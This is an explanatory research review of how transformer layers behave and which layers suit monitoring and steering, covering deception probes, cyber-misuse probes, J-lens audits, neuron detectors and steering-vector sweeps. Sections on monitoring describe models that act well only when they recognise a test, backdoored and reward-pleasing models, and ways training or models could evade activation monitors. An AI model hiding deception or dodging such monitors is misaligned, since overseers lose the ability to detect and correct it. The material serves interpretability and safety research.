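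Layer order mattered most for mathematics and abstract reasoning. In one example, the parallel version of Llama 2 set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated three times 16.50 as 50.50. Scores on common-sense tests fell less. Some calculations therefore seem to need one layer's result before the next layer can continue, although the middle layers can do much of their work in almost any order. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2, but Pythia 6.9B was more sensitive, especially to changes in order.

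### What the second half contributes

Lad's edits treat all the middle layers as roughly alike. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a sharp change halfway through. They worked mostly with Llama 3.1 70B and maths word problems, and measured each layer's addition relative to the length of the stream it reads:

$$c_\ell = \frac{\lVert h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}\rVert}{\lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert}.$$

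This ratio was fairly steady in the first half, dropped around the middle, and recovered slightly in the last few layers. The additions changed direction at the same depth. In much of the first half they pointed partly against the existing stream, which suggests that the layers were erasing content. In the second half they pointed along it, strengthening existing content. This would also explain why repeating late layers made Lad's models more confident.

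The most informative experiment separates a layer's effect on the current token from its effect on later ones. Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier positions in a text and measured the change at later positions. The effects were large when the layer was in the first half of the network and almost zero when it was in the second half, except for a few special layers at the very top. They recorded the largest change across all positions and prompts, which makes the small effects more convincing, although they used only ten problems.

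In Llama 3.1 70B, layers therefore seem to stop supplying content for later tokens about halfway up the stack. The remaining layers still matter for the current prediction, but they build little on each other's results. The layers thus change once, from producing reusable content to producing the next token. Elie's nudges showed a similar drop in smaller models, somewhat closer to the output. The workspace in Sonnet 4.5 continues well beyond that depth, but one can often read a topic from a layer whose contribution no later token uses.

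Csordás and colleagues also asked what a deeper model does with its extra layers. For every pairing of a layer in Qwen 2.5 1.5B with a layer in Qwen 2.5 14B, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller model's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model seemed to carry out the same process in more, smaller steps.

This result is relevant to alternation, although the researchers weren't testing for it. If a deep model went through the whole sequence of stages twice and a shallow one went through it once, the middle of the shallow model should match the deep model at about a quarter and three quarters of the way through. A chart of all the pairs would then show two diagonal bands, but Csordás and colleagues found only one. A second cycle, which a second peak in dimension might suggest, could still be hidden if both models had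 it, or if the stream kept enough from earlier layers to blur the match.

Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that models use later layers more for harder maths problems or for questions with more steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) confirms that Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters underuse their depth, including versions trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. But this may not be inherent to transformers. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, the models did use more depth for later steps of a calculation, particularly when they didn't also have to learn to predict the questions.

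### Tolerance without generality

It is tempting to conclude that the middle layers tolerate editing because their features are general, so that any layer can use them. A simpler explanation is that each layer changes the stream only slightly. Let two neighbouring layers make the additions $f$ and $g$. In the normal order, the stream becomes

$$h + f(h) + g\big(h + f(h)\big),$$

and after a swap it becomes

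$$h + g(h) + f\big(h + g(h)\big).$$

Swapping two adjacent layers changes the stream only through how each layer responds to the other's addition. Suppose each addition is 5 percent as long as the stream, and a 5 percent change in a layer's input changes its addition by 5 percent. Deleting one of the layers then removes about 5 percent of the stream, while swapping them changes it by at most 0.5 percent. So whatever the features represent, a swap should do less harm than a deletion when the additions are small, as Lad and colleagues found.

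The same reasoning accounts for several of Sun's results. If $M$ layers run in parallel and the model averages their outputs, the stream becomes

$$h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(h),$$

so each layer makes only a fraction $1/M$ of its usual contribution. Running the average through again restores some of the missing work, and a block twice as long should need about twice as many rounds. The best number of rounds did rise roughly in proportion to the number of layers, except when the block included nearly the whole model. Sun and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which a layer contributes only once others have prepared the right input, as a painter of wheels waits for the body of a car. Both effects may be at work.

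Small steps can explain why copies of the centre layer did so much damage. Ten equal steps in unrelated, and so roughly perpendicular, directions move the stream about 3.2 times as far as one step (the square root of ten), whereas ten copies of the same step could move it ten times as far. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that repeating the layer pushed the activations away from the region that the other layers share.

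Older results also show that a network can tolerate losing a layer even when that layer isn't general. In the paper that introduced the tuned lens, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose and colleagues deleted single layers from a transformer and found that the first was crucial but removing any other hardly affected the predictions. Late layers tied to the next word were therefore as dispensable as the middle ones. The paper also recounts earlier work by Veit and colleagues, who found that image networks called ResNets survived the loss of a layer while plain convolutional networks did not. Each layer in a ResNet adds to a running total, as in a transformer, whereas each layer in a plain convolutional network replaces its input entirely. Lad and colleagues also attribute part of the robustness to the network's design.

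If the small-step explanation is right, editing experiments provide little evidence about which layers are general, and better evidence that neighbouring layers can read the same stream. Layers could still do different things, since a small step can be specialised, and arithmetic tasks show that some steps have to come in order. A researcher could compare the two explanations by measuring, for every layer, the size of its addition, the damage from deleting it and its accuracy on a broad set of transfer tasks. If size predicted the damage and transfer accuracy didn't improve the prediction, then how well a network tolerates losing a layer wouldn't indicate how general that layer is.

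### Repeating a block without retraining

*LLM Neuroanatomy II* (Ng, 2026) continues a series of blog posts about copying blocks of layers. Working independently, Ng duplicated seven middle layers of an existing 72-billion-parameter model without changing any weights. The enlarged model, RYS-XLarge, reached first place on a public leaderboard that combined six benchmarks.

In a ten-layer model, copying layers 4 to 6 in this way would give the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10. Unlike Sun's copies of the centre layer, the extra layers don't replace any others, and the whole block runs in its original order before it repeats. Ng suspects that repeating the block works because the middle of the model handles content in a form that doesn't depend on language. This would fit Anthropic's finding that English, French and Chinese share some features, but a gain on benchmarks can't confirm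 the explanation.

A second hobbyist tried the method on Devstral, a model with 24 billion parameters, and reported the results in the forum post *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*. Copying layers 12 to 14 raised the score on logical deduction from 0.22 to 0.76, on maths word problems from 0.48 to 0.64 and on programming from 0.72 to 0.78. Each test had only 50 questions, so the programming gain is just three questions. The gain in logical deduction is too large to be chance in a single comparison. However, because the starting score was so low, the copies may have improved the model's reasoning or just its ability to answer in the expected format. Anyone who tries many blocks and keeps the best will also overestimate the benefit.

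When Sun and colleagues ran layers of Llama 2 7B two or three times, the model performed worse than normal. Repeating layers outside the middle can also help. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, found that duplicating the first attention layers once or twice often improved results considerably, and Lad's gains came from late layers. These experiments differ in what they repeat, but together they make it hard to treat a layer's repeatability as a sign that its features are general. A model with a repeated middle block alternates only if its features become less general within the block and more general again at the start of the copy, and none of these experimenters measured that.

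### Models that loop by design

A looped language model runs the same layers several times, both in training and in use. Some looped models also have layers before and after the loop that run only once. Looping lets the model do more calculation without more weights, which developers hope will help it reason. Csordás and colleagues found that a small model with shared layers used more of its depth on arithmetic than a standard transformer did.

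Each pass through a loop might go through the whole sequence of stages, from raw input to prediction, or all the passes together might form one long sequence. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared four models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* and found that which of these happens depends on the model's design.

| Model | Layers outside the loop | What happens in each pass |
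|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | none | the full sequence of stages, much as in an ordinary Llama model |
| Parcae 770M | before and after | stages like those of a matching model that runs its loop once |
| Retrofitted Llama | before and after | only the middle stages of the original Llama |
| Huginn-0125 | before and after | attention unlike any ordinary model's, with content that improves over about ten passes |

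The comparison with ordinary models rests mainly on how widely each layer spreads its attention, which is a poor measure of generality. Blayney and colleagues therefore also trained linear probes to answer ARC Easy science questions from each layer, and applied the logit lens to the same layers. Within a pass, as in ordinary models, the probes generally did best in the middle layers and the logit lens generally improved towards the end.

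Ouro comes closest to alternation in the strict sense. Within each of its later passes, logit lens accuracy starts high, falls and then rises again. The early layers turn a vector that was nearly ready for output into something else, and the late layers prepare it for output again. Ouro has no separate layers after the loop to prepare the output, so the last layers of the loop have to do it, and they have the same weights in every pass. The cycle results from reusing the layers, so it is no reason to expect one in a model whose layers all have their own weights. The probe results also come from a single set of questions, so a broader transfer test would be needed to show that generality recovers in each pass.

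Retrofitted Llama is closer to one long rise and fall. It is an ordinary Llama converted into a looped model, in which the layers before and after the loop kept their original roles and the loop only prolongs the middle. Huginn's passes also continue one another to some extent, since probe results improved sharply over about the first ten passes and then levelled off.

In every model except Ouro, the passes soon became nearly identical. For Parcae and Retrofitted Llama, Blayney and colleagues can partly explain this with a formula for the stream $x_t$ after pass $t$:

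$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + R(x_t, e).$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are matrices, $R$ covers everything nonlinear, and $e$ is the original input, which these models feed in again at every pass. The formula doesn't hold for Huginn, which rescales the stream at every layer. If we ignore $R$, the stream settles when $A$ shrinks differences. For example, if $A$ halves the stream, any difference from the final value also halves with each pass, and less than half a percent of it remains after eight passes. Once the stream has settled, it still changes from layer to layer, but each layer produces the same vector at every pass. Any rise and fall in generality within the loop would therefore repeat indefinitely without the model computing anything new about the text.

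Blayney and colleagues tested the formula on small versions of Parcae in which a single number, $\rho$, replaced $A$. They trained the models with eight passes on average and at most sixteen, then ran them for up to 128. With $\rho = 0.25$, the pattern of attention within each pass stayed the same and the predictions remained good. With $\rho = 1$, the stream kept growing, the pattern drifted and the predictions got worse. Ouro's pattern also drifts beyond the number of passes used in training, and its developers had already found that its performance falls there too.

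## Which layers to monitor, 2023 to 2026

Monitoring is a practical test of how general a layer's features are, because developers train a monitor on one set of examples and then rely on it for new text. A probe trained to detect deception in English role-play may later have to detect a lie in Chinese or a loss hidden in a spreadsheet, so it needs features that don't depend on wording or language. If the middle layers contain the most general features, as most of the transfer tests suggest, they should be the best place for the probe.

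The argument for monitoring late layers is that they are closer to what the model will do. A middle layer may represent deception only because the input is a novel about a con man, and it doesn't contain what later layers have yet to compute. But the next-token probabilities normally determine the last layer's activation completely. If a model is about to write that "the tests passed", and the probabilities are the same whether or not the tests did pass, no probe on that layer can distinguish the two cases.

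### Early truth probes

Researchers built early monitors of this kind to tell true statements from false ones. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small classifier on a model's activations for this purpose. Marks and Tegmark reported that true and false statements separate along linear directions across several datasets (recounted in Yoo and Skapars, 2026, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*).

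Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that Levinstein and Herrmann then found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated versions of their own training statements. A probe can do well on simple statements by learning which words belong together. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" contain the same associations, so a probe that had learned only associations would get one of them wrong. Accuracy on familiar statements can't expose this problem, and it can also be a poor guide to the best layer to monitor.

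### A layer sweep with invented numbers

Researchers usually choose a layer with a layer sweep, training the same kind of probe on every layer, or every few layers, and comparing the results. The table shows an invented sweep of a 32-layer model, with probes all trained on role-play conversations. Each score is an AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

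| Layer | New role-play responses (familiar) | Insider trading (for choosing the layer) | Deliberate underperformance (final test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 24 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 28 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 32 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Layer 28 is best on familiar data, but the layers from 16 onwards are hard to tell apart there, because an AUC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.016 with 100 deceptive and 100 honest responses. The differences between these layers are much clearer on the insider-trading responses, where layer 16 is best.

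The highest of eight scores is often partly due to luck, so 0.84 is probably a little too high. The researcher therefore needs a second unfamiliar dataset, and should not look at it before choosing a layer. Layer 16 scores 0.74 there, which is the figure to report. Layer 20 does slightly better, but switching to it now would mean using the final test to choose the layer. Someone who had relied on familiar data would have chosen layer 28 and scored 0.58.

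An AUC also doesn't depend on the threshold above which a monitor flags a response. If every score rises by the same amount on new data, the AUC stays the same, but many honest responses may now score above the threshold. The threshold therefore needs testing on unfamiliar data as well.

### Predicting wrong answers

Real sweeps can look much like the invented one. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. They ranked the answers by how doubtful the probe found them, discarded the most doubtful first, and measured the average quality $Q$ of the rest. The score compares this with a random order and a perfect one:

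$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{Q_{\text{probe}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{perfect}} - Q_{\text{random}}}.$$

For example, if the random order gave 0.6, the perfect order 0.8 and the probe 0.7, the score would be 0.5. A negative score is worse than chance. The table gives the results for questions with short answers. The training data for the middle column came from a range of other datasets, some of them for the same task.

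| Model and signal | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on other datasets | Trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, probability of the answer | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B, middle layer | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, last layer | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 9B, probability of the answer | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

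Stacey and colleagues also compared Llama's layers on a smaller group of datasets. Most layers did about equally well on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data the early and final layers lost far more accuracy than the middle ones. The gap widened as the data became less like the training data. This is the best direct evidence that middle layers are better to monitor, but it concerns mistakes, which a model can make without intending to mislead.

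On a different task, however, even the middle-layer probes did worse than a method that needs no training and rates an answer as more reliable if the model gave it a high probability. The last layer's activations determine those probabilities, yet the last-layer probe did worst of all. It may have learned cues that worked only on the training questions. The researchers also averaged the activations over the whole answer, which may have made the probabilities hard to recover.

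For long answers, such as summaries, probes on either layer did little better than chance on unfamiliar data, partly because of the automatic scoring of the answers. When an AI judge scored them instead, Llama's middle-layer probe reached 0.33 on familiar data and 0.14 on a different task.

The choice of tokens, like the choice of layer, made almost no difference on familiar data but mattered on a different task. With middle-layer activations averaged over the answer, the probes scored 0.58 on familiar data and 0.25 on a different task. With the last token alone, they scored 0.57 and 0.09.

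### Deception probes

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on simple facts, each presented once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The statement was the same both times, so the probe had to pick up the effect of the instruction. According to Natarajan and colleagues, it reached AUCs above 0.96 on tests in which a model hid insider trading or deliberately underperformed. But it sometimes flagged honest responses, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. They may therefore detect a broader property than deception, much as in the example of the novel.

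Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of this type on Gemma 2 9B. They varied the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer (20, 25 or 31 of 42). The instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in AUC and the layer for only 2.7 percent. In Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0 and 5.8 percent.

Despite the apparent contradiction, this result and Stacey's are both consistent with a broad middle region in which the exact layer matters much less than the training examples. The three Gemma layers all lie between about 50 and 75 percent of the way through the model, so the comparison left out the first and last layers, where Stacey's probes did badly on new data. The percentages also depend on how much each factor varied, so more similar instructions or more widely spaced layers would have narrowed the difference.

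The team used layer 20 for the remaining experiments. With the original instructions, the probe's average AUC was 0.689 over ten deception datasets. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Layer 20 therefore contained the information, but the original probe used the wrong direction. On one dataset, in which a model lies under pressure about facts it knows, the original probe scored 0.374, so it tended to rank honest responses as more deceptive than the lies. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised this to 0.697.

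No single pair of instructions worked well on every dataset. The best pair overall averaged 0.721, while choosing the best pair for each dataset gave 0.797. The second figure is biased upward because the researchers chose the pairs after seeing the results. Still, the argument for general layers depends on deception being a single property to detect, and a bluff, a white lie and a concealed trade may not share one.

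Yoo and Skapars found a similar problem in Llama 3.1 8B. They used layer 15 of 32 because an earlier study had found it best for transfer between kinds of deception. A probe trained on role-play scored 0.87 and 0.71 on two insider-trading tests and 0.61 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on the test data scored between 0.87 and 0.95.

They then asked whether some directions within the layer transfer better than others. They computed the principal components of the role-play activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most, and kept the first 100. A probe restricted to a subset $S$ of them gives an activation $h$ the score

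$$s(h) = w \cdot (V_S^{T} h) + b,$$

where the columns of $V_S$ are the chosen directions. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ still come from role-play alone. By checking each candidate subset against labelled examples of the new kind of deception, Yoo and Skapars found small groups of 8 to 15 directions that transferred much better. The AUC on the harder insider-trading test rose from 0.706 to 0.929, and on underperformance from 0.606 to 0.832. A developer couldn't use this method on deception nobody has seen yet, but it shows that suitable directions exist.

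A second method needed no examples from the new data. A language model compared the role-play responses with the highest and lowest values along each direction, described the difference, and rated how likely it was to apply elsewhere. A probe restricted to the 19 highest-rated directions scored 0.881 on the insider-trading test but only 0.662 on underperformance. The directions that transferred tended to have more abstract descriptions, while the ordinary probe relied heavily on surface details of the role-play.

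This supports the idea that abstract features make better monitors. However, abstract and superficial features can share a layer, so choosing a good layer is not enough. The experiment covers one model, one layer and one source of training data, and the researchers did not delete the directions to test whether the model's behaviour depends on them.

### Probes for Gemini and probes on every layer

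*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at the middle layer. The argument for late layers is weaker here because these probes monitor what a user asks for rather than what the model is about to do.

Most of the training examples were short, but some test prompts contained more than 900,000 tokens. The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. If a 900,000-token prompt contains a 500-token attack whose tokens score 10, and all the other tokens score −1, the average is −0.99. A harmless prompt would score −1, so the attack is almost undetectable. The table shows the results for several monitors, in percent.

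| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe, which learns how to weight tokens | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 35.5 |
| Probe using the highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 42.5 |
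| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 20.7 |

All four probes use the same layer, so the choice of layer isn't why the first two failed on long prompts. Changing how the probe combines tokens solved most of the problem, and so did training on long prompts, but the training cost 22 times as much. Neither change helped much with the disguised attacks.

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. A probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. They also tried letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain 8 percent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, though the margins of error are wide.

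A developer can also monitor every layer instead of choosing one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, combines a probe with a separate classifier that reads the text. The probe uses activations from every layer, according to Kramár and colleagues. Weighting the probe and the classifier equally was nearly optimal, and it improved resistance to attacks more than combining two text classifiers did. The probe apparently detects signals that the text classifiers miss.

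That comparison shows the value of reading activations, but not whether combining all the layers works better than using the best single one. Liu's weighted averages of layers did work better on most linguistic tasks, but those tests didn't include the large changes in data that a monitor has to handle. A probe that reads every layer can also learn from more accidental cues, so it needs to be tested on unfamiliar data like any other probe.

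### J-lens audits

A probe detects only what its training examples define. The J-lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say, needs no such examples, so it can reveal problems nobody thought to look for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used it to audit models during safety tests. Words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in the workspace layers even when the model's output contained nothing similar. In other cases, the lens showed that a model had detected a bug in some code or had identified suspicious search results as an attempted prompt injection.

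After a language model was trained to be an assistant, some of these readings showed reactions such as concern about safety while the model was still reading the user's message. A monitor in the middle layers could therefore flag a problem before the model starts its reply. The lens would be much less useful in the last few layers, where the readings switch to the next token.

The lens also listed "fake" and "fictional" when a model seemed to recognise that it was in a test. When the researchers deleted the directions for these words from the activations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that had otherwise stayed hidden. This suggests that good behaviour in a test can depend on the model recognising the test, though this explanation is convincing only if deleting other directions does not have the same effect.

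Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models deliberately trained to have faults. One learned to please the flawed automatic graders used in training, and the lens listed "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens listed "secretly" and "trick". These cases are easier than a real audit because the researchers already knew there was a fault. The lens produces a list at every token and layer, so a few suspicious words will appear in its lists for almost any long text. To use these words to detect faults, a developer would have to know how often they appear when nothing is wrong.

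Better lenses would be easy to adopt. For example, the J++ lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey still uses one matrix per layer, so an auditor can substitute it for the original without changing anything else.

### Neurons as detectors

Individual neurons can serve as detectors of harmful text without further training. In the second part of their November 2026 work, Shone and Dunlap used either an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons in open models, based on the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions of the neuron, and the J-lens reading of its output. These detectors generally recognised harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

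Neuron detectors should therefore be most useful when a developer has no labelled examples of the behaviour, as with a new kind of misuse. They also don't require finding a single best layer. Shone and Dunlap found in the first part of the work that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a detector could plausibly combine neurons from different depths.

Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions. Some of the fine-tuned models had backdoors, hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger in the prompt. Others had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Looking at which neurons had changed helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. Most of the methods tested for making models forget hazardous cybersecurity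 knowledge seemed to hide it rather than remove it, which an auditor could easily have missed by looking only at the models' answers.

### Behaviour that monitors could miss

The J-lens may miss behaviour that training has made so routine that it no longer requires deliberate reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the part of the activations that the lens can read, the model still spoke fluently, understood its input and drew many simple conclusions, and its performance fell mainly on more complex reasoning. If training made a certain kind of deception routine, words such as "trick" might never appear in the workspace. A probe could still detect the deception because it can use the whole activation, but training the probe would require labelled examples of that deception.

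Models might also learn to evade monitors. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes that detect harmful requests from users, and leaves open whether they would withstand a model that tries to avoid detection. The danger is greatest if developers use the probe's score as a training signal. Training can lower the score by removing the harmful behaviour or by moving the evidence to directions the probe doesn't measure, and developers can't tell which happened from the score alone. A language model labelled the study's data, and the evaluation leaves out passages without a label. If those are the unclear cases, the probes would do worse in practice than in the evaluation.

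These weaknesses matter more as other ways of monitoring become less reliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey warned that reading a model's output and written reasoning may reveal less as models do more of their reasoning internally. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

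## Which layers to steer, 2023 to 2026

A monitor only needs a layer from which it can read the relevant information. A steering vector also needs later layers that respond to the edit in the intended way, so the best layer for one purpose may not suit the other. The basic steering operation is

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ its strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from whatever $v$ represents. Developers usually repeat the addition at every token the model generates.

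### What the choice of layer changes

For a small edit, the Jacobian behind the J-lens gives a good idea of what happens next. If $J$ is the Jacobian from layer $\ell$ to the last layer for a particular prompt, the final stream shifts by about $\alpha Jv$. Apart from the final rescaling, the score of token $u$ then changes by about

$$\alpha\, w_u \cdot Jv.$$

After the last layer, $J$ is the identity matrix, so the edit makes tokens more likely if their output vectors point along $v$. Adding a vector for France there can promote the word "France", but if the prompt is a question about a capital city, no later layer remains to retrieve "Paris". Adding the same vector in a middle layer can change which facts the model retrieves, but the effect is harder to predict because it passes through many more calculations.

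Attention in the later layers can also carry an edit to other tokens. In the two open models that Elie tested on long texts, an edit beyond the middle layers had 2.3 to 2.4 times less effect on later tokens, whether two or four thousand positions away. A developer who edits only the user's prompt would therefore do better to avoid roughly the last third of the network. The choice of layer matters less if the developer repeats the edit at every new token.

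The same steering vector is also a relatively smaller edit in later layers, because the residual stream grows with depth. A vector of length 10 is 20 percent as long as a stream of length 50, but 5 percent as long as a stream of length 200. A sweep that uses the same vector length at every layer therefore favours early layers. According to *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to make a model talk constantly about the tower, the best strength was around half the typical size of a layer's activation, and the useful range was narrow.

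### Layer sweeps from Llama 2 to Qwen2.5

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested every layer of two chat models. They steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), refusal and corrigibility (accepting correction or changes). Turner's method had used a single pair of prompts, but this one averages over hundreds. Each pair repeats a multiple-choice question and ends with a different answer letter, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations at the answer letter:

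$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right).$$

Steering had the most effect on new questions at similar layers for all seven behaviours. The best layer was 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the larger model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Steering had little effect on sycophancy, although the layer was close to the best. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

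Steering worked best at layers soon after those where the behaviours became easy to read. For refusal, the activations for the two kinds of answer separated suddenly at layer 10 of the smaller model. When Panickssery and colleagues added the vectors from layer 13 at other layers, they worked even better at some earlier layers, but their effect dropped steeply around layer 17. The model may have already used the relevant information by then, which fits Csordás's finding that layers in the second half of a larger Llama model contribute little to later tokens. The growth of the residual stream may also have contributed, but it is too gradual to easily explain such a sudden drop.

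The main sweep used only one strength in each direction, so a different layer might have worked best at another strength. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, repeated the sweep on four models and then tried nine strengths at nine layers around each initial peak. The table numbers layers from 0.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layers for the seven behaviours | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 |
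| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 |

Each model had one fairly narrow range of good layers, with no sign of alternating good and bad ones, but the best depth in Llama fell outside Qwen's range. *PERSONA* (2026) also found a late optimum in Qwen2.5 7B, using vectors for personality traits. It tested layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, and layer 20 had the strongest average effect and was best for eight of the ten vectors. The agreement suggests that the late optimum comes from the model rather than from the behaviours tested, though *PERSONA* used only one steering strength and tested only every fifth layer.

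*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) reported that middle to late layers work best for traits such as sycophancy and malice. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used that result to choose layers 16 and 20 of OLMo-3 7B, so its success at those layers doesn't independently confirm that they work best.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested detection and steering at the same layers. They used 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For steering, an AI judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($a$), followed the user's instruction ($b$) and read fluently ($c$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

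$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}.$$

An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. A 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0, so a method can't do well by repeating the concept endlessly. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. The detection scores are AUCs.

| Method | Detection, layer 20 | Detection, layer 31 | Steering, layer 20 | Steering, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
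| Difference between averages | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Linear probe | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Prompting | 0.940 | 0.943 | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Moving from layer 20 to layer 31 barely changed how well the difference between averages detected concepts, but it halved the steering score. In the smaller model, the steering score fell similarly, from 0.297 at layer 10 to 0.178 at layer 20 of 26. Each layer was tested on different concepts, drawn from its own autoencoder. This difference is unlikely to explain the decline in Gemma 2 9B, because prompting, which does not depend on the layer, scored almost the same on both sets of concepts. The benchmark tested only two layers per model, so it cannot identify the best layer.

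The linear probe detected concepts very well but steered poorly, even at the same layer. A probe can cancel noise by using numbers that the concept doesn't affect. Suppose a concept raises the first number in an activation, while unrelated variation raises the first and second numbers together. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Steering in that direction would also lower the second number, which the concept doesn't do. The difference between averages is closer to (1, 0), the change that the concept makes.

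Prompting beat every steering method in the larger model, but one reason to steer is that it can add to the effect of a prompt. In Llama 2 13B, a system prompt that asked for corrigible behaviour raised the probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the steering vector raised it to 0.93.

### Features that detect a concept and features that produce it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a related distinction among the features that sparse autoencoders learn. They first used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that each feature's direction favours. The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that are also on this list. For the output score, they strongly increased the feature while the model read the neutral words "In my experience," and measured how likely the best-ranked token on the list became.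 If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $V$, the score is the increase in

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p.$$

A feature in layer 8 of one model responded to the word "primary". It had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Increasing it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

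In both Gemma 2 models, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third. Features in between scored low on both measures, and few features anywhere scored high on both.

The "primary" example shows why the best layer for reading can differ from the best layer for writing. An early feature may be a reliable sign that a word is in the input. Increasing it makes later layers process the text as if that word were there, but doesn't necessarily make the model say it. A late feature affects the next word more directly but may reveal little about the text so far.

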